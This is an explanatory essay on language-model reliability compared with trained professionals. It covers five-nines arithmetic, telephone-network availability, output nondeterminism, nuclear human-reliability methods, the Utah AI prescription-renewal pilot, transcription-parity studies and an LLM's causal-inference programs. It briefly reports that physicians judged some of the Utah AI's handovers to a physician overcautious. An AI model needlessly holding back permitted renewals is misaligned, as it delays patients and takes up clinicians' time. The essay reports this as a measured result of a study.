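# Can language models be as reliable as trained professionals, and what would 99.999 percent accuracy require?

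## What reliability means and what 99.999 percent would mean

Large language models are programs that produce text piece by piece, each time computing which piece is likely to come next. Companies now build them into systems that do work people train for years to do, such as answering patients' questions or writing software. Reliability, in the simplest sense, is how rarely such a system gets its work wrong.

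Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 prescription queries a day for a chain of pharmacies, such as whether a patient may have another month of blood-pressure tablets or whether a new antibiotic clashes with what she already takes. Success rates of 99 percent and 99.999 percent look similar, but on average the assistant would get ten queries wrong every day at the first rate and one wrong every 100 days at the second.

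| Success rate | Nines | Failures at 1,000 queries a day | Failures a year | Downtime a year, if the figure means uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | two | 10 a day | 3,650 | 3.7 days |
| 99.9% | three | 1 a day | 365 | 8.8 hours |
| 99.99% | four | 1 every 10 days | 36 or 37 | 53 minutes |
| 99.999% | five | 1 every 100 days | 3 or 4 | 5.3 minutes |

The failure rate is the share of tasks on which a system's result is wrong by a stated standard. Nines are shorthand for the success rate, so 99.9 percent is three nines and 99.999 percent is five. The number of nines is minus the base-ten logarithm of the failure rate, which makes 99.95 percent 3.3 nines. Each further nine cuts failures to a tenth, so going from three nines to five cuts them by a factor of a hundred. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as an order of magnitude, but its own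 example goes from 1,000 failures to 10.

A system's failure rate also depends on its operating conditions, which are the inputs and circumstances it encounters in real use and how often each occurs. Suppose 95 percent of the pharmacy queries are routine refills, on which the assistant fails once in 10,000, and 5 percent involve several interacting drugs, on which it fails once in 100. Overall it fails on about 6 queries in 10,000 (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01). If the chain opens a branch beside a hospital and the share of complicated queries doubles, the unchanged assistant will fail on about 11 queries in 10,000 and drop below three nines.

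Real models' failures can be at least as concentrated as this. Kim and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, many thousands of variants of one school arithmetic problem about coloured juggling balls. About 82 percent of its failures were on variants that used one fraction, 2/7. A tester who left out that fraction would have missed all of those failures. Kim and colleagues' estimated failure rate weights every variant equally, so a class practising sevenths would see a higher rate.

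### Failures per task, per step and per hour

The assistant may need twenty steps to answer one query, such as finding the record, reading the last blood test and checking the dose. If it gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, it will answer about 98 percent of queries correctly (0.999²⁰). To answer 99.999 percent correctly, it could fail only about once in every two million steps.

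The US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They also list a "dangerous failure probability" below 10⁻⁵ for the strictest level of an international standard for electronic safety systems. The number matches five nines, but they give no unit, and a limit per hour is very different from a limit per occasion on which the safety system has to act. At five nines per query, the pharmacy assistant fails about once in 2,400 hours, some 400,000 times as often as the aviation target allows. However, the aviation target covers only catastrophes, and most wrong answers to prescription queries are not catastrophic.

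A pilot programme in Utah, in which an AI service from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, shows the trouble with missing units. Doctronic told the state's regulators that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of cases. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, these were 500 urgent-care cases, not renewals, and the company had reviewed them itself. The state's five-month results, reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, do cover renewals. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. It passed the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, who found the handover appropriate in 69 percent of them and overcautious in the rest. Overall, physicians agreed with about 85 percent of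 the AI's decisions. The company's own public figure is 97 percent, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

A single service has agreement rates of 69, 85, 91, 97 and 99.2 percent, and these need not contradict one another. Subtracting one of them from 100 does not give a failure rate. Where physicians held back from a renewal, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Their request does not show that the renewal would have been wrong. An overcautious handover takes some of a physician's time and makes the patient wait. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the standard, which somebody has to state first.

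### Where "five nines" comes from

The 99.999 percent figure comes from telecommunications and computing, where it describes availability, the share of time a service is up. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so 99.999 percent availability allows about 5.3 minutes of downtime a year. Pipeline Publishing, a telecommunications trade publisher, tentatively traces the figure to design specifications for single pieces of network equipment. People later began to apply it to whole networks, though it is not clear when, and it spread to computing systems too.

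Telephone companies did reach such figures. *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (Kuhn, 1997) recounts that for decades AT&T expected each of its switches to be out of order for no more than two hours in 40 years, or three minutes a year, which is slightly better than five nines. Kuhn estimates that the average availability of the whole US network was above 99.999 percent, based on two years of official reports on outages affecting more than 30,000 customers. But companies weighed each additional nine against its cost, and Bellcore, which served the regional telephone companies, set an objective of only 99.93 percent for local networks, or about six hours of downtime a year.

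Bell's engineers had a separate target for whether calls went to the right place, which none of these figures measures. *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* (Toy, 1978) gives both targets for the Bell System's electronic switches, which were to be out of service for no more than a few minutes a year and to process no more than 0.01 percent of calls incorrectly. That is 99.99 percent accuracy, which allows ten times as many errors as 99.999 percent, for a task far simpler than judging a prescription. According to *No. 1 ESS ADF*, a version of the switch that handled data messages was to be down for no more than two hours in 40 years and to average no more than one error in 100,000 transmitted bits. The second target is 99.999 percent accuracy per bit. At that rate, if errors fall independently, a message of 10,000 bits would still contain an error about one time in ten.

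A service can have high uptime and still give many wrong answers. Suppose the pharmacy assistant has 99.999 percent uptime and 99 percent correctness, with queries arriving evenly day and night. Over a year, downtime leaves three or four queries unanswered, while the assistant answers about 3,650 wrongly. A contract that promises 99.999 percent availability covers only the unanswered queries. These are also easier to deal with, because people notice when a service is down. A silent error, which is a wrong result that looks normal, triggers no check. Bell handled a failed processor by having a duplicate take over. A second copy of a language model cannot take over in that way, because nothing signals that the first has given a patient the wrong dose.

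### Average accuracy, consistency and severity

Two aspects of correctness are consistency, which is how often a system gives the same result when someone repeats a task, and severity, which is how much harm an error does. An average success rate doesn't measure either.

Two assistants each answer the same ten queries ten times, and each gets 90 of the 100 answers right. Assistant A is always right on nine of the queries and always wrong on the tenth. Assistant B is right nine times out of ten on every query, and nobody can predict which attempt will fail. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish the two with a measure that takes the share of successful runs on each task, *p*, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages the results over the tasks. Assistant A scores 1, the maximum, and Assistant B scores 0.64. A gets the maximum despite always failing one query because the measure covers only consistency.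 A pharmacist who knows which query A fails can handle it herself. With B, she has to check every answer or ask each query several times and take the majority answer, which would not help with A.

Suppose A's one bad query leads it to print an old telephone number on a label, while B's scattered errors include a doubled dose of a blood thinner. Both are still 90 percent accurate. Rabanser and colleagues grade breaches of a system's operating rules as low, medium or high in severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The weights are a convention, and there is no reason to think a high-severity breach is exactly four times as bad as a low one. More importantly, they keep this score out of their overall reliability average, because a system that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent would otherwise get a respectable average.

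Kuhn measured telephone network outages in customer-minutes, the number of customers affected times the length of the outage. Overloads accounted for only 6 percent of outages but 44 percent of customer-minutes, while software failures accounted for 14 percent of outages and 2 percent of customer-minutes. Counting outages alone would therefore make software failures look like a bigger problem than overloads.

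### Why the same question can get different answers

Some of Assistant B's inconsistency comes from how language models generate text. A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a setting called temperature controls how the next token is chosen. *LLMbench* (2026) explains that when the temperature is above zero, the software picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities. At zero, it always picks the most probable token. Since each token depends on those before it, one early difference can change the rest of the reply.

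Setting the temperature to zero should make a model's output repeatable, but on commercial services it does not fully do so. One cause is rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if one adds from the left, but 101 if one adds the two small numbers first. The chips that run a model do many such sums, in an order that changes with the number of requests they are processing together. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that the resulting differences occasionally reverse the ranking of two closely matched words. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Willison (2025) relays the argument of the AI company Thinking Machines that this varying load is the primary cause. The company wrote routines whose results do not depend on the load, and ran a small model repeatably with them. Higher numerical precision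 also helps, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Output can also change because providers may update a model without notice while keeping its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. Finally, the temperature setting does not work on some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interface rejects the setting for such models, while DeepSeek's accepts it but ignores it.

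How much a model's output varies between identical runs depends on whether one compares wording or accuracy. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in roughly 24 percent of exact repeats at temperature zero with GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. But different wording can carry the same answer. In *MemCode* (2026), six runs of a system built on that model, over the same 1,540 questions, gave overall accuracies within 0.84 percentage points of each other, or about 13 questions. Individual answers may have varied more than that, because a question that changes from right to wrong offsets one that changes from wrong to right. Setting the temperature to zero makes output steadier, but not always more accurate. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures across 90 combinations of model, text length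 and hardware, and temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in only 60 percent of them.

### The model and the system around it

For a patient in Utah, the model is one part of a service that also includes set questions, rules for calling in a clinician, physicians, and a list of about 190 medicines that leaves out pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables. According to Nonalgorithmic, the pilot is designed so that physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards, and then the system works alone unless its rules call for a clinician. The same model could therefore have three different failure rates, because a physician who reviews a wrong renewal beforehand can stop it, one who reviews it afterwards can only discover it, and later on there may be no physician reviewing it. In practice, the AI completed fewer than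 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January to September, so a failure rate for those completions alone would leave out about three-quarters of the requests.

The telephone network's 99.999 percent reliability similarly depended on its machines, programs and staff together. About half of the software in a switch served to detect and correct errors, Kuhn reports, and operators watched the switches around the clock. People also contributed to failures. Toy attributes 20 percent of the downtime due to the switches' processors to hardware, 15 percent to software, 30 percent to mistakes in procedure and 35 percent to recoveries that went wrong. A reliability claim about a prescription service also has to cover its machines, programs and staff together.

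Two questions remain about these systems. Can they match a trained professional at the same work, and what would it take to reach 99.999 percent accuracy and prove it? Human reliability analysts, the engineers who estimate human error for risk assessments, put ordinary trained performance at about one error in 100 to 1,000 actions. An accuracy of 99.999 percent allows one error in 100,000, a standard 100 to 1,000 times stricter. By Kim and colleagues' arithmetic, measuring so low a failure rate to within about a tenth of its value would take some ten million ordinary test runs.

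## How often trained professionals make mistakes

Human reliability analysis began in the 1950s, when Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, studied human error in aircraft weapon systems, and it developed further in the nuclear power industry. It estimates the human error probability, the chance that a person gets a defined task wrong. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Kelly and Boring, 2009), gives a range of one error in 100 to 1,000 actions for average performance.

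Most methods for estimating such a figure follow similar steps. The analyst describes the task and breaks it into parts, using written procedures and watching and questioning the people who do the work. The analyst gives each part a base error probability, then scales it up or down for conditions such as time pressure or inexperience. The next adjustments are for recovery, the chance that somebody or something catches the error before it does harm, and dependence, the chance that one error makes the next more likely. Finally, the analyst combines the parts into a probability for the whole task.

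### Base rates and multipliers

SPAR-H, a simplified method that the Commission uses to assess events at nuclear plants, has only two base error rates, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. "Diagnosis" covers all the thinking a task needs, from making sense of conflicting instruments to deciding to act. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012) explain in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* that the action figure comes from error rates in pressing a button or turning a dial. They tell analysts to include both parts unless there is a strong reason to leave one out, because people rarely act without thinking first. The starting point for an ordinary task is therefore about 0.011, or one error in 90 attempts. Very little of what a pharmacist does with a prescription query is as simple as turning a dial, so the action rate of one in 1,000 is the wrong figure to quote for her.

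The analyst then rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, equipment layout, fitness for duty, and how the organisation runs its work. Time has the widest range of effects. Too little time makes failure certain, barely enough multiplies the error probability by 10, some extra time divides it by 10, and a great deal of extra time divides it by 100. A condition keeps a multiplier of 1 if it makes no clear difference or if the analyst knows too little about it.

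Kelly and Boring estimate how often a crew would fail to restore a plant's service water after losing it. They treat the diagnosis as easy and leave it out, so the base probability of failure is 0.001. The crew has just enough time (a factor of 10), the task is highly complex (5) and stress is high (2). Together these factors raise the estimate a hundredfold, to about one failure in ten, with no change in the crew's training.

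Multiplying in this way can give a probability above 1. If the combined multiplier for a diagnosis were 200, the error probability would be 2. For such cases, SPAR-H corrects the error probability to *bM* / (*b*(*M* − 1) + 1), where *b* is the base value and *M* is the combined multiplier. The corrected value can never exceed 1, and in this example it is 0.67.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, dates from 1986 and gives the analyst finer control over each condition. The analyst first matches the job to one of a short list of generic tasks, each with its own base value. Every adverse condition has a largest possible multiplier *m*, and the analyst judges what proportion *p* of the full effect applies, from 0 to 1. The condition then multiplies the error probability by 1 + *p*(*m* − 1). Suppose an operator has to return a system to its normal state by following a procedure,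 a task with a base value of 0.003, and everything about the situation is bad:

| Condition | Largest multiplier | Proportion that applies | Resulting factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Having to unlearn one technique and apply an opposite one | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Misjudging the danger | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflict between immediate and long-term aims | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

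The factors multiply to about 90, which raises the estimate from 0.003 to 0.27, or from one mistake in 330 attempts to more than one in four. The analyst has to judge the proportions, and the estimate depends heavily on them. Replacing both entries of 0.8 with 0.5 would lower it to 0.16.

### An emergency, step by step

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the oldest of the widely used methods. Alan Swain and others developed it at Sandia. For each small step in a task, the analyst finds the nearest match in a handbook of tables and adjusts its error probability for stress and experience, then for dependence. The analyst then adds up the probabilities of all the routes to failure. Kelly and Boring complain that people often misapply THERP by looking up a figure for a whole task without analysing the steps.

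*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) gives error probabilities for operators dealing with a small leak of reactor coolant. An operator following a long list of instructions without checkboxes has a 0.01 chance of skipping any particular step. The chance of misreading a number is 0.001 on a digital display, 0.003 on a dial, 0.006 on a chart recorder and 0.01 on a graph. The chance of picking the wrong switch is 0.003 when similar switches are placed together and distinguished only by labels, and 0.001 when the panel groups them by function.

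These figures describe the same licensed operator on the same day, so the tenfold difference between reading a display and reading a graph comes entirely from the equipment. This makes it hard to give a single human error rate for any profession. Error rates may differ more between a pharmacist with a well-designed screen and one with a faxed page than between a good pharmacist and an average one.

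The leak puts the crew under moderately high stress. Bell and Swain double the error probabilities for simple steps and multiply them by five for tasks that require continuous monitoring or several decisions at once. In one simple step, the senior operator sends a junior colleague to adjust valves elsewhere in the plant. Stress doubles his chance of forgetting to do so from 0.01 to 0.02. Others in the control room, including a second licensed person, may remind him. Bell and Swain expect this to happen about half the time, which only offsets the effect of stress and returns the probability to 0.01.

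The junior operator works from spoken instructions and has nobody to remind him of his three jobs, which are on three levels of the plant. His chance of forgetting each job is 0.01, which stress doubles and his protective clothing doubles again, to 0.04. Bell and Swain acknowledge that some analysts would find this too pessimistic. The chance that the senior operator gives the order and the junior operator does all three jobs is 0.99 × 0.96³, or about 88 percent. Trained people following a known procedure therefore have about a one in eight chance of omitting at least one of the four steps, and any of these omissions could contribute to a system failure.

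Many errors are much less serious than others. Bell and Swain list 27 that control room operators might make. They count nine as contributing to system failure and sixteen as not contributing, and they set the other two aside for separate study. Counting every error would give a very different failure rate from counting only those that endanger the plant, so the choice of standard matters as much for people as it did for the prescription service in Utah.

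### What a second person adds

Two careful people can make a task almost free of error, but this depends on their errors being independent. If they are, and each person gets the task wrong once in 1,000 times, both will get it wrong only once in a million times. That is a tenth of the error rate permitted by 99.999 percent accuracy.

Swain and Guttmann (1980) warn against this calculation in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, the draft edition of the THERP handbook. In their example, an operator has to reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance, and the system works if either one is open. The chance of forgetting the first valve is 0.01, and an operator who forgets the first is sure to forget the second. The chance of forgetting both is therefore 0.01, not the 0.0001 that multiplying would give.

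Swain and Guttmann define three levels between independence and complete dependence. If a task has error probability *N* on its own, then after a failure on the task before it the probability rises to *N* + *d*(1 − *N*), where *d* is 0.05 for low dependence, 0.15 for moderate and 0.5 for high. The probability therefore moves 5, 15 or 50 percent of the way from *N* to 1. For two people who each have an error probability of 0.001, the results are as follows.

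| Dependence | Chance that the second person fails once the first has | Chance that both fail | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Low | 0.051 | 0.00005 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Moderate | 0.15 | 0.00015 | 1 in 6,600 |
| High | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even low dependence between two people makes a joint failure about 50 times as likely as it would be if their errors were independent. To reduce the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the second person can miss no more than 1 in 100 of the first person's errors. At low dependence, she misses about 1 in 20. Two people can therefore reach 99.999 percent accuracy together only if their errors are very nearly independent. The same arithmetic applies to several language models that vote on an answer.

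How independent two checks are depends on how people carry them out. Swain and Guttmann use the example of somebody checking his own tax return. If he adds up a column of figures from the top both times, dependence is high and he will probably repeat any mistake. If he adds from the bottom up the second time, dependence is low but not zero, because he may have written a 3 that looks like an 8 and can misread it whichever way he adds. If he waits a day and starts afresh, the arithmetic is more or less independent. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misunderstand it again for the same reason, so they assign high or complete dependence to that kind of error.

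The prescription queries fall into the same two groups. A second pharmacist who recalculates a dose from the patient's weight will probably catch a multiplication error. But if both pharmacists learned the same outdated rule about a drug interaction, they will approve the same wrong prescription.

Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when a shared weakness defeats several checks at once. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a technician who calibrates three safety instruments. If he had an independent 0.01 chance of getting each one wrong, he would get all three wrong one time in a million. But he uses the same test equipment for all three, and there is a 0.01 chance that he sets it up incorrectly. If he does, the first instrument seems to need adjusting, so he adjusts it. When the second also seems to need adjusting, they expect him to become suspicious and check his equipment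 nine times in ten. Otherwise he adjusts the second and third as well. The chance of three wrong instruments is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, which is a thousand times higher than if the errors were independent.

They then refine the estimate by assuming that half of the wrong set-ups would make the instruments look badly out, which a competent technician would question much sooner. They give him a one in 10 chance of letting the first large discrepancy pass and a one in 100 chance of letting the second pass. This lowers the overall figure to about one in 2,000. Nearly all of the remaining errors come from set-ups that are only slightly wrong, because small discrepancies look like the ordinary drift that the technician expects to find. These are the human counterpart of a language model's silent errors.

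A check also helps less the later it happens. In another example from the handbook, a technician takes a back-up diesel generator out of service every Monday to test it and has a 0.01 chance of forgetting to reconnect it. An inspector then checks his work and misses one such mistake in ten. The generator therefore stays disconnected until the next Monday in one week out of 1,000, which makes it unavailable 0.1 percent of the time for this reason alone. Adding a check at the start of the fifth day, which misses one mistake in twenty, only reduces this to 0.06 percent, because a disconnected generator has already been out of service for four days by then.

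People who check work also tire. Whaley and colleagues note that people are bad at monitoring for long periods and that their performance typically drops after about 30 minutes. Swain and Guttmann likewise expect operators to check the instruments most carefully when they first take over. They expect the chance of noticing a fault that sets off no alarm to fall quickly after that, then level off at a low value. A physician who reviews hundreds of correct renewals to find a single error has a similar task.

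Later methods keep the idea of dependence but try to explain its causes better. The Commission's newer IDHEAS methods include a general framework and IDHEAS-ECA, a version for assessing events and plant conditions. In these methods, the analyst asks how a first failure changes the situation in which people take their next action. The technician's first failure is the faulty set-up, which makes every later reading misleading.

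### How far to trust the estimates

All these numbers are open to the objection that experts largely made them up, and Swain and Guttmann come close to agreeing. They drew on laboratory studies, incident reports, interviews and their own experience as psychologists. Where they found no data, they used their judgement, for which they "make no apology". They call some results speculations that they hope others will verify. According to Kelly and Boring, the data behind the finished method came from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, along with expert estimates.

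Swain and Guttmann chose their values for dependence by judging which results seemed believable. They first tried a scheme in which low dependence meant that one person's error moved the other's chance of error 25 percent of the way to certainty, but they dropped it because the gap between low dependence and none seemed much too large. They also rejected a logarithmic scale because its answers for rare errors seemed unrealistically small. They settled on 5, 15 and 50 percent for low, moderate and high dependence. Under these values, two people at low dependence would fail together once in 20,000 times, compared with once in 4,000 under the earlier scheme, and no experiment decided between the two.

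Asking more experts does not necessarily help. Kelly and Boring warn that people who know a subject well may still be poor at turning what they know into probabilities, that one confident expert can dominate a group, and that two experts who agree about a risk may put different numbers on it. They say an expert's estimate should not replace measured data. The result can also depend on how finely the analyst divides the work. For the same pharmacist and query, an analyst who treats the query as one task in SPAR-H starts from an error probability of 0.011, while one who splits it into ten steps at 0.003 each gets about 0.03.

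The methods account for some of the uncertainty in their estimates. In an example from Kelly and Boring, a typical estimate of 0.001 has an error factor of 5, which means the analyst expects the true value to lie between 0.0002 and 0.005 nine times out of ten. Bell and Swain say that these limits are judgements, not statistical confidence limits.

Swain and Guttmann meant their figures for comparing one arrangement of equipment and staff with another, and for rough comparisons between plants. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three can still show which of two control panels is safer. Kelly and Boring also report that THERP does at least as well in validation as any other technique, though this is only partly reassuring because the other techniques are methods of the same kind. The claim here doesn't need precise estimates, because 99.999 percent accuracy requires an error rate a hundred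 times lower than the better end of average performance. Estimates that were wrong by a factor of ten would not close that gap.

A more serious problem for a comparison with language models is that Swain and Guttmann have the most confidence in their estimates for routine operations that follow rules. Bell and Swain say there is relatively little information about errors of interpretation or decision-making, which matter most when a physician makes a diagnosis or a pharmacist assesses a drug interaction. Most of the handbook's estimates were already extrapolated to nuclear plants from similar tasks elsewhere, and applying them to a pharmacy is a further extrapolation. Bell and Swain advise analysts to use better data wherever they can find them. A count of actual mistakes in the job being studied, with a stated method for finding them, should take precedence over any figure from these tables.

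### Where 99.999 percent falls on the human scale

Kelly and Boring divide human performance into three bands. Each band is applied below to the earlier example of 1,000 prescription queries a day, with each query counted as one task.

| Performance | Error probability | Wrong answers at 1,000 queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1 in 10, up to every time | 100 or more a day |
| Average | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 to 10 a day |
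| Exceptionally good | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 10 to 100 days |

A success rate of 99.999 percent is at the top of the exceptional band. Kelly and Boring say that people are much less reliable than typical hardware. They add that regulators are tempted to push estimates of human error rates even lower, but that this is "not realistic".

SPAR-H has the same limit. An action with a great deal of time to spare gets a multiplier of 0.01, which lowers the base error probability from 0.001 to 0.00001, and any other favourable condition would lower it further. Whaley and colleagues suggest that analysts never give a single human error a probability below one in 100,000. They expect typical values to lie between one in 10 and one in 10,000 for actions that operators take after something has gone wrong.

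They defend the limit with an example about heart attacks. They say men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour. If the estimated chance of an ordinary mistake during an hour-long task is one in 1,000, an analyst can ignore the possibility that the operator will collapse. If it is one in a million, collapse is as likely as the mistake, and an estimate that leaves it out can't be right. For a task that lasts a minute, the chance of a fatal heart attack is 60 times smaller, so the example by itself would allow a much lower limit. Their broader argument applies to tasks of any length. There are practically endless unlikely ways to fail, and as the estimated chance of the likely ones shrinks, the unlikely ones that nobody has listed come to account for most of the risk.

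The limit is a rule for analysts and does not prove that no person has ever done better. It applies to one error by one person. The Commission's guidance on good practice also recommends a minimum probability of one in 100,000 for several errors in combination, to make analysts consider whether one error makes another more likely. Whaley and colleagues allow a lower figure where there are good grounds for treating the errors as nearly independent. An organisation can therefore claim to do better than any of its members if it can show that its checks do not share a weakness.

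The lowest error rate that Whaley and colleagues let an analyst use is one in 100,000, and even that is too high for one person working alone on a long task. A pharmacist who fails that rarely on each of a query's twenty steps, with nobody to catch her errors, will still get about one query in 5,000 wrong. To reach 99.999 percent accuracy on whole queries, she could fail on only one step in two million, which is twenty times below that limit.

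## Comparing a model with a professional on the same work

To find out whether a language model makes fewer mistakes than a pharmacist, somebody has to give both the same work and count their errors.

Suppose the pharmacy chain compares a pharmacist with an AI assistant on 500 prescription queries. Both need the same information. If the pharmacist can open the patient's record and the assistant sees only the typed question, the test mostly measures the value of the record. Both also need the same tools, such as a drug interaction checker, and enough time, because rushing the pharmacist would favor the assistant. The chain has to state how skilled its pharmacist is. The people who mark the answers shouldn't know which ones came from the assistant, because they may forgive a colleague or be hard on a machine. They also have to record how serious each error is, or a needless trip back to the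 doctor will count the same as a double dose.

Even careful researchers can get very different human error rates for the same work, as Microsoft and IBM did in 2016 and 2017 when each had professionals transcribe the same telephone calls.

### The same calls, two human error rates

The recordings came from a test set that NIST, the US standards agency, used in 2000. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in the CallHome part, people chat with friends and family. The word error rate is the number of words that a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript.

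Researchers had long cited 4 percent as the human error rate in transcribing conversational speech. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced that figure to a "personal communication" and measured the rate themselves. They added the recordings, without comment, to the weekly work of a commercial transcription firm, where one person typed each transcript and a second listened again and corrected it. Microsoft's own system made very slightly fewer errors than the transcribers, and the team announced that it had reached human parity.

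IBM's researchers thought the human error rates looked high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had the transcription company Appen pick people with a good record and teach them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Three transcribers worked separately, spending 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of speech, and a senior colleague checked their work.

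| Transcript | Word error rate, Switchboard | Word error rate, CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's measurement, ordinary commercial work | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's measurement, transcriber 1 after checking | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| IBM's measurement, transcriber 2 after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's measurement, transcriber 3 after checking | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

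Microsoft's system made about 20 fewer errors than its transcribers on the 21,400 words of Switchboard. On the 21,600 words of CallHome, Microsoft's and IBM's counts of human errors differ by about 970. Saon and colleagues at IBM used their best transcriber as the human standard and concluded that no system had reached parity yet. They called parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

*Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017), a Microsoft paper, examines the differences between Microsoft's and IBM's measurements of human transcribers. Microsoft's transcribers heard short, separate segments from one side of a call, as the system did. That satisfies the rule about equal information, but it takes away context that people can use and the system of the time could not. IBM's transcribers had the whole conversation, which probably helped most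 with the private references in family calls. Microsoft's transcribers left out the word "I" 73 times on CallHome, compared with 20 times for IBM's best transcriber. IBM chose that transcriber by scores on the test itself, which favours the human side. Microsoft also favoured the human side, by adjusting spellings and conventions through trial and error until the human transcripts matched the reference better.

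Neither company's figure was wrong, but the claim of parity became narrower. Microsoft's system had matched the accuracy of a high-volume transcription service, but not that of selected people who took their time. Stolcke and Droppo call the human benchmark "a moving target", because more transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would make still fewer errors. IBM's comparison also depended heavily on the transcriber. On Switchboard, its system did slightly better than one of the three checked transcribers and worse than the other two. On CallHome, it did worse than all three, even before anybody had checked their work.

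People and systems with equal error rates can also make different errors. Stolcke and Droppo found that people and the system mostly got the same short words wrong. When they showed conference visitors pairs of faulty transcripts, the visitors picked out the human one in 188 of 353 trials, hardly better than guessing. But the system often wrote "uh-huh" where the speaker had said "uh", and people rarely did. A speaker says "uh" to keep their turn and "uh-huh" to tell the other person to go on. In a transcript of a patient considering an operation, that mistake could make hesitation look like consent, yet it adds no more to the word error rate than writing "a" for "the".

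### Twenty programs against nine teams

The size of errors matters even more when a result is a number that somebody will act on. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) compared a language model with entrants to a 2016 statistics competition. Each entrant wrote one program, without seeing the data, to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. Treatment had not been assigned at random, so simply comparing treated and untreated people would give misleading results. The organisers had generated the outcomes by computer, so they knew the right answers.

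Nine teams of PhD-level statisticians had entered. The comparison also includes nine programs that the organisers later built from features of the best entries, and six simple or dated methods as a low baseline. Perrett and colleagues gave the original instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, the most advanced OpenAI model for such work when they ran the test, and had it write 20 separate programs. They ran each on all 7,700 datasets.

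Three of the 20 programs crashed. For the other 17, Perrett and colleagues calculated a typical error (the root mean square) in standard deviations of the outcome. Statisticians call a treatment effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. Five programs had typical errors of about 3, 1,160, 2,570, 112 billion and 219 billion standard deviations. Eight did about as well as the middle-ranking teams, and none matched the best.

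| Standard | Programs that met it, out of 20 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | 17 | 15% |
| It runs and makes no catastrophic error | 12 | 40% |
| It is about as accurate as a middle-ranking team | 8 | 60% |
| It is as accurate as the best teams | 0 | 100% |

Even for one standard, 20 programs give only a rough estimate of the rate. With eight of the 20 unusable, the true share of unusable programs could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 64 percent.

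Eight of the 20 programs used a ready-made software package for a method called causal forests, and all eight ran and gave reasonable estimates. For another eleven, the model wrote code from scratch to make the treated and untreated groups alike by counting some people more heavily than others. Two of those eleven crashed, and five produced all the enormous errors. Some reweighted the data wrongly, and others gave extra weight to the observations that they estimated worst. None of the 20 used Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that has regularly been among the best on this kind of problem.

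Typical errors among the human entries had a standard deviation of only 0.029. Among the model's programs it was 58 billion, and it was still 709 after Perrett and colleagues removed the two worst. But these figures measure different things. No human team was asked to start over twenty times, so the first figure covers nine or more entries by different people, while the second covers one model's repeated attempts at the same job.

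The entrants were also not average statisticians. They had chosen to enter, presumably because they believed in their methods, and they could test their programs on invented data before submitting them. Perrett and colleagues reject the objection that better instructions would have helped the model, because writing such instructions takes an expert. That is a good reply if the instructions would have given statistical advice, but a weaker one for the three crashes, since anyone can run a program once to see whether it crashes.

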